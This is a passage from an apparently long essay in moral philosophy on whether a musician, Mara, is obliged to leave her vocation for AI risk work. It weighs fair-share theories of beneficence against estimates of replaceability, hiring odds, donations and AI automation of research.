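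Even if these defences fail and Mara has a duty to take the job, society might have no right to impose it on her, as Kagan argued against Heyd. G. A. Cohen, whose ideas about value Lange borrowed, explored this distinction between duty and enforcement in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) with the example of a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection* (Gerald Lang, 2016) calls her Sarah. She would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 a year. Her second choice is to be a gardener on £20,000, the salary that equality would give everyone, and her last is to be a doctor on £20,000. She would have a good life as a doctor, and the community would benefit far more than if she gardened, even at the higher salary.

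Society therefore seems forced to give up one of three things. It can pay Sarah £50,000 and lose equality, let her garden and lose a doctor, or compel her to practise medicine and lose freedom of occupation. Cohen answered that Sarah could become a doctor for £20,000 because she believed it was right. People who act on their own moral convictions do not act unfreely, so society would keep all three. This solution doesn't by itself imply that Sarah has a duty to choose medicine. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that egalitarians like Cohen must accept that talented people have such a duty, for the sake of the less fortunate.

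Cohen rejected "Stalinist force" and gave four reasons. People would hide their talents to avoid conscription, and planners would lack the information they needed to assign jobs well. Fear of punishment would make it hard for anyone to act from a sense of justice. The state would also use intimate knowledge of what pleases and bores each person to control them. He admitted he wasn't satisfied with these thoughts.

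Lang also objects that the first two reasons are practical difficulties, which seem out of place in a theory about an ideal society. He thinks the third is false, because a person can refrain from murder on moral grounds even though the law punishes murder. Cohen had conceded that in a truly just society he would see nothing wrong with the state assigning jobs by law without coercion, if it had the necessary information. Lang asks why the state could not then enforce that law once people stopped obeying it. Fabre adds that Cohen's case against forced labour is hard to reconcile with his support for compulsory taxation.

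In *Freedom of occupational choice*, Otsuka (2008) finds a firmer basis for this freedom in self-ownership, a person's right over her own body and powers. He thinks this right explains why a state may tax Sarah's income progressively but may not conscript her. By the same reasoning, a government could tax Mara to pay for AI policy analysts but could not order her to become one.

A man with a rare blood type has a right over his body, so no doctor may take his blood against his will. But he may still act wrongly if he refuses to give a pint that would save a child. Pummer describes the stronger view that people's rights over their bodies also limit what morality can require of them. He doesn't defend it, and he thinks it can be wrong to let a stranger die even if the stranger has no right to be saved.

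Freedom of occupation might also count against the duty itself. Lang compares Cohen's demand with a moral rule against sex before marriage. Even if the law didn't enforce that rule and believers followed it willingly, it would be implausible partly because of how much freedom it would deny people. John Rawls, whose theory of justice Cohen was criticising, valued the choice of an occupation as a route to self-realisation. His followers can therefore object to a moral duty to practise medicine as well as to a law requiring it. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, likewise appeals to this freedom to defend higher pay for people in useful jobs. The comparison with sex shows that freedom can count against a moral rule, but following the rule against premarital sex doesn't save lives, whereas working to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe might.

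Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, argues that Sarah's duty depends on why there are too few doctors. If bombs are falling and the war office can't spare another £30,000, a doctor who keeps gardening is failing to do her share. In peacetime, if doctors are scarce because the government has capped their pay, the remedy is to raise the cap. One commenter replied in Cohen's defence that justice can require a person to help even if she can't solve the whole problem.

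Holbo's remedy would work for some AI vacancies, since an employer short of good applicants can offer more money. But the 8 billion people who would benefit from Mara's work can't easily pool their money to pay her. If donors and governments don't pay on their behalf, her salary may be far below what her work is worth to those 8 billion people.

Holbo also reports Cohen's suspicion of anyone who claims to garden for self-fulfilment but would stop for an extra £30,000. If Sarah would give up gardening for money, it is hard for her to say that she could not give it up to meet the needs of sick people. Similarly, if Mara would leave music for triple the pay but not to save 80 lives, her claim to live for music is less convincing, unless she needs the money for something as important as the music.

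## A duty limited to a fair share

Holbo's doctor, who keeps gardening while bombs fall, does wrong because she leaves her share of the work to other people. Liam Murphy built a theory of beneficence on the same idea, first in a 1993 article and then in his book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). In the book, he argued that people who call utilitarianism too demanding are doing little more than defending the status quo. His own objection was that utilitarianism is unfair to those who follow it, because when most people do nothing, the few who comply have to make up for them.

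### No more than if everyone helped

Murphy proposed a collective principle of beneficence, which treats doing good as a shared project. Its main part is the compliance condition, which requires that a person's duties not grow because other people neglect theirs. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, breaks the calculation of a person's duty into three steps. Mara first imagines a world in which everyone does as much good as they can from now on. She then estimates how well her own life would go in that world. Finally, in the actual world, she helps others as much as she can without making her life worse than it would be in the imagined one.

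L. Jonathan Cohen (not the G. A. Cohen who wrote about Sarah) had defended a similar view in 1981. In his example, which Schroeder (2013) retells in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, ten people on a desert island have plenty of food and ten have very little. Eight of the well-fed people each feed one hungry person, and the other two hungry people go on starving. Cohen thought those two should blame the two who gave nothing, even if the eight who gave still have food to spare.

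Murphy limits how much a person must lose, not how many hours she works or how much good she does. Tomas could test models for the safety team at his present pay and lose almost nothing, so he might have to do it for his whole career even if everyone around him did nothing. The limit doesn't protect the well-paid Mara either, because her life would go better in policy, although Pummer would let her refuse. It matters for the original Mara, who would lose the equivalent of five good years.

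How much this limit protects Mara depends on who would do the work if everyone complied. According to Schroeder, Murphy thinks the group should divide its work in whatever way does the most good. With millions of willing people, it would pick those who were good at AI policy and would miss their old jobs least, so Mara could probably keep her piano career. But if only 40 people in the world could do some piece of safety research, they might have to devote their careers to it even if everyone else complied, and their fair shares would then be as demanding as anything Singer required.

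### Gina's two job offers

Cholbi applies the idea of a fair share to choosing a job. Gina, who enjoys laboratory work and is finishing a master's degree in biochemistry, has two offers. A university wants her to do basic immunology research, which might lead to treatments for unpleasant but not life-threatening diseases. A company called ChemStart wants her to lobby officials to approve a drug that helps premature babies fight infection and could prolong hundreds of lives a year. She would probably do more good, and do it sooner, at ChemStart.

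Cholbi thinks joining ChemStart would be admirable but that Gina may choose the university instead. If she had to take this job because it did the most good, she would also have to take every later job that did, and might never return to the laboratory. Several of her classmates could also do the lobbying. He argues that people share the duty to improve the world, so Gina owes only the part that would fall to her if everyone did theirs, and useful research can fulfill it.

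He concedes that it might be reasonable to require Gina to take the lobbying job if this were the only time she had to put her own interests aside, or if no other biochemist could do it. Either condition might hold for AI work. 80,000 Hours believes the next few years may be decisive, and if it is right, people might be asked to make this sacrifice only once in their working lives. An engineer with an unusual skill might also be the only person who could do a particular job. Mara has a stronger case for declining, because plenty of people can learn policy analysis and because Cholbi leaves the choice of a career, as opposed to a job, largely to the individual.

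Cholbi expects a larger share from people who have benefited from just institutions, have led happy and prosperous lives, or have more jobs to choose from. He warns that some comfortable readers may owe more than they expect. He recognises that many people will never find a job that lets them do their share, and says they should make up the difference through volunteering or charity. But he doesn't say how large a share is, and doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely. His verdict on Gina is therefore hard to check, because it assumes that her research would contribute enough.

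### 160 hours

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an adequate response to AI risk needed one million full-time workers, far more than do such work now, and that 500 million people could contribute. An equal share would be 0.2% of a working life, or 160 hours out of 80,000, which is four ordinary working weeks. If the danger lasted only five years, an equal share would be 20 hours.

Mara would also owe a share of the effort to solve other problems, such as extreme poverty. She might owe more than the average person because she has a good life and a funded offer. But even ten times the average share would be 1,600 hours, or less than ten months of full-time work. She would owe a whole career only if her share were 500 times the average.

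Specialised work can't be divided this way. If Mara spent 100 hours on the reading and conversation that 80,000 Hours recommends to newcomers, she would have 60 left, which would run out in the second week of her new job. Five hundred people doing the same could not replace one competent analyst. One of them has to make the work a career, and the other 499 have to contribute something else.

The obvious alternative to changing careers is to give money. If Mara earns $40,000 a year, a 0.2% share is $80. If 500 million people each gave $80 a year, they would raise $40 billion, enough to pay a million workers $40,000 each. If each worker cost $200,000, each person's share would rise to $400. The arrangement is fair to the workers only if their pay makes up for what they lose, and no salary would make up for Mara's loss of her music. But some people would gladly take the job, and in each group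 of 500, the other 499 could pay one of them to do it. More donations won't fill a job if the employer already has the money but can't find a suitable person.

Political action can also count as a contribution. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) borrows an account of voting from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared votes to forces acting on a moving object. On this account, every vote for the winner helps to elect her, even if she would have won without it. Mara could therefore contribute to a collective response by voting for a candidate who would regulate AI companies, or by persuading her friends to.

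Murphy's principle still requires her to use her sacrifice where it does the most good, even if she would find another contribution more agreeable. An hour spent voting would use up only one of the 160 hours she owes.

### When others walk away

The usual objection to the compliance condition uses a version of Singer's pond case. Jane and John pass two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice, but John walks on. Horton (2011) writes in *Fairness and Fair Shares* that Murphy accepts that Jane need not save the second child once she has saved the first. Noggle repeats a larger version from Arneson, in which 100 people are drowning and Mel is one of 100 bystanders beside 100 life preservers. The others do nothing, and Mel has done her fair share after throwing one life preserver.

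A defender could say that Jane's second rescue might leave her no worse off than she would be if everyone complied. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which the second rescue does leave the rescuer worse off. You ruin your shoes saving one child, and the other passer-by leaves without saving the second. Saving the second child yourself would ruin your expensive watch. If everyone had complied, he would have saved that child and you would still have the watch, so the limit permits you to keep it and leave the child in the water.

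Schroeder points out an even odder result, which Murphy acknowledges. Anyone who would be better off overall if everyone complied has no duty to help at all, even by tossing a life preserver. This could easily happen with AI. If full compliance lowered Mara's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would give her almost five extra months of life in expectation (1% of 40 years). Unless her share of the work would be a greater burden than that gain, she would have no duty to reduce the danger, because other people's neglect of it would already make her worse off.

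The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) responds to the complaint that helpers should not suffer for other people's failings. It argues that the people who need help should not suffer for those failings either, and that they would suffer much more.

Schroeder argues that Murphy and Cohen are wrong to divide a group's duty into separate portions. In his example, a piano trio agrees to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and Bob and Carol paint only two-thirds of the house. David would hardly be satisfied if they told him that they had each done their third and that he should complain to Alice. Similarly, if people together owe the world protection from dangerous AI, Mara can't fully answer a complaint about the unfinished work by showing that she has done her 160 hours. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the trio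 made David a promise, while 500 million strangers have made no agreement with anyone.

Even if Jane must save the second child, Mara might not have to do more than her share, because her extra burden is much larger than a watch. Horton thinks it is unfair to require people to do more than their share, but that this objection is stronger when the extra cost is higher. It is too weak to excuse Jane, but it could be decisive when the cost is very high, even if others would benefit greatly. Mara would be doing 500 people's shares of the work and giving up her vocation to do it, so she has a far stronger complaint than Jane.

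Finley agrees that people who do their part must also do at least some of what others leave undone, but blames the unfairness on those who don't do theirs. They wrong both the people they fail to rescue and the rescuers who have to replace them. After more than 300 migrants died when a boat sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy's navy began a rescue programme credited with saving some 200,000 people in a year. Italy accepted that it had a duty to rescue people and still asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost.

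Finley is inclined to think that this unfairness doesn't reduce the rescuer's duty but affects what the people who did nothing might owe her afterwards. If that is right, Mara could have a good claim to compensation from everyone who ignored the danger and still have to take the fellowship. But Finley deliberately leaves open how much extra a rescuer must do. The drowning cases show that someone can be required to lose a watch because others did nothing, but not that she can be required to lose a vocation. Horton's version of the fairness objection explains why the two might differ.

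### If later generations also do their part

Mogensen argues that the comparison with full compliance makes the duty to relieve poverty lighter but makes our duty heavier when the far future is at stake. What we do for the far future is worth more if later generations also do their part. Savings keep earning returns only if nobody squanders them, and preventing a catastrophe now achieves much less if our successors recklessly cause another. Suppose humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century after this one. It would last about five more centuries on average (1 ÷ 0.2). If later generations cut the risk to 1%, it would last about 100 centuries, so surviving the present danger would be worth 20 times as much.

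Mogensen argues that Murphy's limit doesn't count earlier generations' failures to save more and be more careful with dangerous technology, even if those failures left us with more to do. The limit compares a person's life with how it would go under full compliance "from that point on". Murphy's reason for the limit is that people who shirk remain responsible for their own duties, but the dead can no longer carry theirs out. Cohen worried that people would contribute less if they expected others to cover for them, but the dead can't respond to incentives.

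Mogensen concludes that fair-share theories are "toothless" against demands that come from the far future. This is true in his savings model, where each generation saves 97.5% of what it produces when everyone complies. A limit set by full compliance therefore barely reduces what people must give up.

AI risk work may be different, because Murphy's limit concerns sacrifice, and a more valuable future doesn't always require more sacrifice. If one million workers are enough, making the future 20 times as valuable makes their work 20 times as important without adding an hour to anyone's share. The share grows only if additional workers would reduce the risk further. An equal share would be 1,600 hours if ten million people could do useful work, and 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, if 100 million could. With 10^16 lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk might justify adding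 another worker, so Mogensen's argument could apply to Mara if extra workers kept helping. But it seems more likely that a field would run out of useful work for newcomers long before it employed 100 million of them.

Mara's share would also be smaller if everyone alive now complied fully, including the executives who decide how fast to build AI systems and the officials who could restrain them. If they were all trying to do the most good, they would presumably take fewer risks, and the world would need fewer analysts to persuade them to be careful. Some hard technical problems would remain, but Mara's share could be well below 160 hours.

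### A duty with some latitude

Noggle recommends an imperfect duty, an idea he takes from Kant, which leaves people some freedom over when, how and whom to help. It is hard to say exactly what such a duty requires. Schroeder suggests asking, for any sum of money, whether a person may give less. If the answer is always yes, she has no duty to give. If there is a minimum, her duty is to give that minimum, and she has no freedom over the amount.

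Noggle accepts the vagueness. We can tell whether a student is serious about philosophy without knowing how many articles she must read, just as we can tell that someone is bald without counting hairs. He also explains how one commitment should affect another. In his example, Amy says that touring Europe and restoring her Mustang matter equally to her. She doesn't have to give up the trip to pay for the restoration, but she should travel more cheaply and spend some of the savings on the car.

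For someone moderately well off, Noggle suggests giving something like the traditional tithe. A tenth of 80,000 hours would be 8,000, or 50 times the equal share of AI risk work, but those hours would have to cover every other cause as well. He also says that a beneficent person need not sacrifice her most fundamental projects, but should respond to emergencies and "golden opportunities". His examples of these, such as muddying one's clothes to rescue a child, require much less than the fellowship does.

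Vogt finds another limit in Kant, who thought people also have a duty to develop their own abilities. Vogt argues that this duty significantly restricts what they owe to others. If so, Mara may owe it to herself to compose, as well as wanting to. But she would also develop abilities as a policy analyst, so the duty gives her a reason to do some kind of demanding work and perhaps a weaker reason to stay with music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* reports general agreement that ordinary morality does not require severe sacrifices, such as a doctor entering a life-threatening epidemic without protective drugs and equipment.

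### Has a nurse already done enough?

Cholbi lists medicine, education and care work among the fields where people can do their fair share or more. A nurse might accept everything 80,000 Hours says about AI and still feel that she is already doing her part, and Cholbi would probably agree.

Brennan (2025), in *Beneficence Beyond Charity*, extends this defence to almost everyone. He argues that people fulfil many, and perhaps all, of their duties of beneficence by doing normal productive work. A mechanic who fixes cars helps strangers, even if he does it for the money. Brennan is right that work can help others even when it is paid, and critics who count only donations overlook that help. But he takes no position on how much people owe, so his argument cannot show that normal work is enough. If it always were, Tomas could turn down the safety team because shoppers find his employer's website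 useful.

Murphy's principle may demand more of the nurse than Cholbi's, because it depends on what she loses and not only on what she gives. If she loves her work and earns a good living, she may have sacrificed nothing, so she could still owe whatever she would have to give up if everyone complied. A nurse who had turned down a much easier life to do the job might owe nothing more.

On Noggle's view, if the nurse cares about people in general as well as her own patients, she has very likely made other people's welfare a central part of her life. She may refuse to retrain in AI policy without casting doubt on that commitment. But if her hospital asked her to spend a weekend planning for an outbreak of an engineered virus, her years of nursing would not by themselves justify refusing.

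## How much one person's switch would change

The estimate that Mara's switch would save 80 lives is based on the assumption that it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100 million. Singer, Scheffler, Pummer and Murphy all need a figure like this to work out what she must do, and even Williams did not think the number of lives at stake was irrelevant.

### Three numbers

The effect of one person's switch is roughly the product of three numbers:

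*chance of getting a job × share of the work that nobody else would have done × effect of the job on the risk*

Suppose Mara has a 30% chance of getting a job in AI policy, and 20% of what she did there would not have happened without her. On average, her switch would then have 6% (30% × 20%) of the effect of the work done in that job. For the switch to lower the risk by one in 100 million, all the work she would do in the job over her career must lower it by about one in six million.

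If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by that much, together they would lower it by 0.17 percentage points. That doesn't seem wildly optimistic. If the chance of a catastrophe were otherwise 5%, the whole field would cut it by about a thirtieth. But nobody has measured this, and Mara's 80 lives would become 800 if the field achieved ten times as much, or eight if it achieved a tenth as much. Some of the work might even raise the risk, for example by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release.

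### The chance of getting a job

Jobs and training programmes in AI risk work attract many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post based on 25 interviews with experienced people trying to enter the field and people who recruit for it, mentions 670 applications for a single special-projects role. MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 newcomers to AI safety research with about 100 mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Of the 445 applicants who listed policy and strategy among their interests, 17 (less than 4%) got an offer.

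Mara already has a funded place, and people who complete a fellowship do much better. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and estimated that around 80% work in the field. However, he worked quickly, relied partly on his own judgement and could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. The AI company Anthropic, which runs its own programme, has hired over 35% of its past fellows to work full time on safety.

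These figures make 30% look low, but most earlier fellows were researchers, not composers, and fewer of them were looking for work at once. Zurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical programmes in 2026 alone, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field have published about hiring. Some of them will go on to a second fellowship instead of a job. Even if only 1,500 wanted jobs, a field of under 10,000 people would have to grow by at least 15% in a year to employ them. 30% is a cautious guess for a career changer with a funded place, but it is far too high for someone who has just started reading about AI. If she has a 4% chance of a fellowship and a 75% chance of a job after it, her chance of getting a job by that route is 3%, although she can apply to several programmes.

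The first number becomes 1 once Mara has a job offer. Her switch would then lower the risk by one in 30 million and save about 267 lives in expectation, so she would need a prerogative of more than 2,000, instead of 640, to decline. But if she finishes the fellowship and nobody hires her, she can go back to her pupils having lost much less than five good years. Trying for a job is therefore a smaller demand than taking one, and the reasons for taking one are stronger once she has an offer.

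### Who would have done the work otherwise

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. In MacAskill's example, Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, the charity would hire somebody slightly less efficient, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week, a tenth of what she seems to achieve. In the same article, MacAskill guesses that half of what a typical charity worker does would happen anyway. Mara's 20% falls between these two figures.

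Comparing Sophie with her replacement leaves out what the replacement does instead when Sophie takes the job. Todd's student thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls this the Iteration Effect. One person's decision changes what a second person does, which changes what a third does, and a proper estimate has to add up the effects along the whole chain.

Suppose Sophie takes the post and Ann, the runner-up, goes to another charity instead. Ann saves six lives a week there and displaces Bill, who would have saved five and now leaves charity work. Sophie's decision saves two more lives a week, one at each charity. If Ann's new post would otherwise have stayed empty, the decision saves seven more, the one Sophie adds and Ann's six. The total can also fall if someone gives up other valuable work to fill a gap. How much Sophie's choice matters therefore depends heavily on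 whether the field has more good candidates than posts.

There is evidence that someone who turns down a place in AI risk work would be replaced, and by a person who may be nearly as good. When MATS made its 126 offers, it put another 63 people on a waiting list, so a fellow who declined would not have left a place empty. It is also unclear whether her substitute would have been much worse. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Scores on a coding test that counted towards admission had almost no relationship with how well people did afterwards. Mentors rated only people who had been admitted, so the whole pool of applicants may differ more than these results suggest. But near the cut-off, the programme can't be very sure that it has chosen the better candidate.

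However, the interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* also describe posts that stay vacant for months, and some employers who would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Filling such a post adds something even if an equally good candidate would have turned up eventually. If Mara took a job that would otherwise have been vacant for six months, and stayed for two years, at least a quarter of her work would not otherwise have been done. New posts matter too, because the people she displaces can take them. MATS, for example, planned to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time positions within a year.

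### Why an added worker may do less than the average

The one-in-six-million figure is an average over 10,000 people, but the size of the field is uncertain. 80,000 Hours wrote in April 2025 that under 10,000 people worked full time on reducing the risks, and that only a few thousand worked on some of the most important aspects. Organisations known for AI safety had roughly 1,100 staff that year, but this count leaves out academics and others who do similar work elsewhere. If those 1,100 people accounted for the whole 0.17 percentage point reduction in risk, each would contribute one in 660,000 on average.

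But Mara would be an extra worker, and an extra worker's contribution can be quite different from the average. People tend to start with the projects that look most valuable, so later arrivals choose from what is left. If the total reduction in risk grows with the square root of the number of workers, an added worker achieves half the average. If instead every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount, an added worker in a field that has grown from one person to 10,000 achieves about a ninth of the average (1 ÷ ln 10,000). In that case, for Mara's job to lower the risk by one in six million, the whole field would have to lower it by about 1.5 percentage points, nine times the original figure. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth, or whether the field follows either.

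A shortage of supervisors is a more specific reason. MATS interviewed 23 recruiters, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they described plenty of able juniors but too few senior people to train them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the mentoring gets worse. An extra junior may therefore take up time that would have gone to another junior or to the senior's own research.

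The average may also depend on a few exceptional people. If a tenth of the workforce does nine-tenths of the good, the others each do, on average, a ninth of the overall average. A newcomer who can't tell which group she will be in can still use the overall average to estimate her impact, but Mara would have to ask whether a composer with a year's training is as likely as anyone else to do exceptional work, such as writing a briefing that changes a law.

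Some people add more than average because they relieve a shortage. Zurek points out that an organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to grow, so filling that post could let it hire several researchers. The same is true of a research manager, who need not be a great researcher.

### Scarce skills and personal fit

*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum post from February 2026, asks how a field can be neglected when every vacancy seems to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. Part of the answer is that employers are short of particular skills, and few of their many applicants may have them. One recruiter in *New talent is coming to AI safety* did regularly find at least 20 candidates who seemed ready for the next stage, but others met people with impressive CVs who did poorly on a sample of the work.

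MATS's interviewees most wanted technical researchers with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. For policy work, they wanted people with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make rules, and the interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government. Zurek adds information security specialists, senior operations staff, and people who understand both the technology and the politics to the list. She found very little recent evidence about policy organisations, however.

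Grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation should fund, are even scarcer. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 of them work on AI safety worldwide, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is more than $3 million per grantmaker. If one of them chose projects 10% better than her replacement would, she would do about as much good as a donor who gave over $300,000 a year.

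Employers also seek out candidates. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that 80,000 Hours' headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. They draw on a database of more than 16,000 candidates, but have helped place just over 40 since 2025. Although many people in the database may not have been looking for a job, the figures are consistent with employers wanting someone quite specific.

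Personal fit, meaning how well a person suits a particular job, therefore affects all three numbers. Someone with a rare skill is more likely to get the job, would leave a bigger gap if she declined, and will probably do more once she is there. The table gives invented figures for four people.

| Person | Chance of a job | Work nobody else would do | Effect of the job on the risk | Overall reduction in risk | Lives saved in expectation |
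|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner in a crowded speciality | 3% | 5% | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 40 billion | 0.2 |
| Mara, with her fellowship | 30% | 20% | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Tomas, with an offer from the safety team | 100% | 20% | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 30 million | 267 |
| Senior manager for a post that is hard to fill | 80% | 75% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 4,800 |

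The manager's switch does 24,000 times as much good as the beginner's, although none of the individual figures is absurd. General advice to "switch to AI" applies to both of them. Even the beginner would save eight years of life in expectation (0.2 lives of 40 years each). That is more than five, so Singer's strong principle could still require her to make a sacrifice like Mara's, though almost any prerogative would excuse her.

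Fit is also a reason for Mara to look beyond policy analysis. If she has spent ten years running a music school and dealing with its budgets, staff and parents, an operations job might suit her better than writing about treaties. But Zurek warns that moving from business into a senior operations role in AI safety takes enormous effort, because employers also want people who know the field.

### When AI does more of the work

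MacAskill and Todd assumed that a worker's replacement would be another person, but increasingly it may be an AI system. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the share was under 1% in February, and Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the research. It carried out none of the measured work entirely on its own.

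Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude grade them, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. But generous grading alone can't explain such a large change in six months. The measure covers building AI systems at one company, not policy analysis, but research on making AI safe uses many of the same skills as building it.

Inventing new methods has proved harder to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success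 is easy to check, on which AI now makes progress, from the much wider range of work that research involves. AISI's *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

This favours people with judgement and experience over people who would mainly carry out instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software, and found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. Employers told MATS that senior engineers notice and correct bad code written by AI, while juniors often accept it and have to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

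So AI may reduce what a beginner adds while increasing what an expert adds. Mara would be a beginner in policy, however good a musician she is. Some of her work would be persuading officials and building trust with people who disagree, which an AI system can't easily do for her. The rest would be reading, summarising and drafting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on Epoch's own tasks, including planning research projects. In October the two best models averaged 65% against the standard Epoch sets for its staff. In November a newer Claude model averaged 82%, although no model fully met the standard on any task.

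Judgement may not stay scarce either. Anthropic also compared the next steps that Claude and a human researcher chose at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Faster AI progress leaves a new worker less time to make a difference. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that, by simple extrapolation, AI research will be fully automated in less than a year, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into obstacles. Mara would need a year of training,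 so she would have only one year of useful work if human analysts could make a difference for two more years, but nine if they could do so for ten. Each year of work might matter more if the period is short, but someone who already has the right skills could use that time much better than someone who has to learn them first.

### Paying someone better suited

Mara could keep her music and help pay for an analyst who would be better at the job. Sophie's donations from her lucrative job would have paid for two people to do the charity work in her place. MacAskill added that Sophie was hard to replace as a donor, since whoever took the job instead of her would probably have given little away.

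Mara's income is much smaller. Suppose she earns $40,000 a year and an AI policy analyst costs an employer $200,000, including office space and support. If Mara switched, she would add 6% of a worker in expectation (30% × 20%). To add as much by donating, she would have to give $12,000 a year, which is 6% of the cost of an analyst and 30% of her income. If the analyst were twice as good as Mara would be, $6,000, or 15% of her income, would be enough. That is a lot for a music teacher, but many people would rather give up 15% of their income than their vocation.

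A better-paid person with weak prospects in the field should find giving still more attractive. An accountant on $100,000 whose switch would add the same 6% of a worker could match it by giving between 6% and 12% of her salary. Tomas already has an offer, so he would add 20% of a worker by moving. To do as much for the safety team while staying at the retailer, he would have to give $40,000 a year, or $20,000 if the money paid for somebody twice as good.

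These sums assume that donations fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done, but donors can be replaced too. Zurek thinks that well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which might have paid for the same analyst. If so, Mara's gift would only free some of the foundation's money for its next choice. If only half of her gift led to extra work, she would need to give twice as much, and $6,000 would become $12,000 again. But the foundation's staff are too busy to consider every promising project, and it avoids some kinds of project. A small donor who knows of a good project that the foundation has missed or can't support may add more than these figures suggest.

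More money also can't fill jobs when there aren't enough qualified people. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month and provides up to $8,000 a month for computing on its non-technical tracks. A three-month programme therefore comes to up to about $43,000, plus housing, meals and travel, so by giving $12,000 a year Mara could pay for one fellow roughly every four years. The fellow would still need a mentor, and the field is short of mentors. Zurek also expects that if Anthropic sold shares to the public, far more money would flow into AI safety than the field could manage well. Each extra dollar would then do less, and experienced managers and grantmakers would be more valuable. That gives someone with those skills a reason to take the job, but it supports Mara's switch much less because she doesn't have them yet.

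### What would narrow the estimate

Some of the uncertainty comes from a lack of simple records. Zurek found no reliable estimate of how many people worked full time on AI safety in 2026, and almost nothing public about whom policy organisations want to hire. A survey of employers could provide both, and could also record how long each post stayed open and how many candidates met the standard. Fellowships could report separately on people who came from unrelated careers, since Mara can learn little about her own prospects from those of a computer science graduate.

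Replaceability is harder to measure but not impossible. Clay calls the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway the great unanswered question about these programmes. MATS could start by comparing the later careers of people on its waiting list with those of the fellows it only just admitted. The two groups should have been very similar when they applied, so a large difference would suggest that a place in the programme had affected people's careers. Employers could also record where their second-choice candidates went next, which would trace part of the chain Todd described.

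Researchers can't directly measure how much a job lowers the risk, because an AI catastrophe that kills everyone could happen only once. They can observe smaller things, such as whether an analyst's proposal became law or a company repaired a fault that a safety team found. But they would still have to guess how much the law or the repair lowered the risk, and sensible people's guesses could easily differ by a factor of ten.

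Mara can find out more about her own case by asking an organisation that hires policy analysts whether it would ever consider someone with her background, and by asking the fellowship who would get her place if she declined. If the fellowship has a dozen people waiting who are nearly as good, the share of her work that nobody else would have done is probably closer to 5% than to 20%. At 5%, the estimate of 80 lives saved falls to 20.

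## What switching costs people, and the effects of calling it a duty

If Mara's switch would save only 20 lives, a prerogative of 160 is enough to let her decline. The size of her loss matters just as much. If switching took the equivalent of one good year from her life instead of five, she would need a prerogative of 800. Her five years are invented, but people who change careers do suffer real losses, and researchers have tried to measure some of them.

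### Money, people and skills

The financial cost of switching is the easiest to count, and some people would earn more. 80,000 Hours pointed out in April 2025 that many AI risk jobs pay well, and Mara, on $40,000, might earn more as an analyst. But a lawyer who left a $180,000 job for one at $100,000 would lose $400,000 before tax over five years. Anyone who retrains without a funded place may also have to live on savings. Applying takes time too. If 20 employers each set ten hours of forms and test tasks, an applicant will spend five working weeks on them and may still not get a job.

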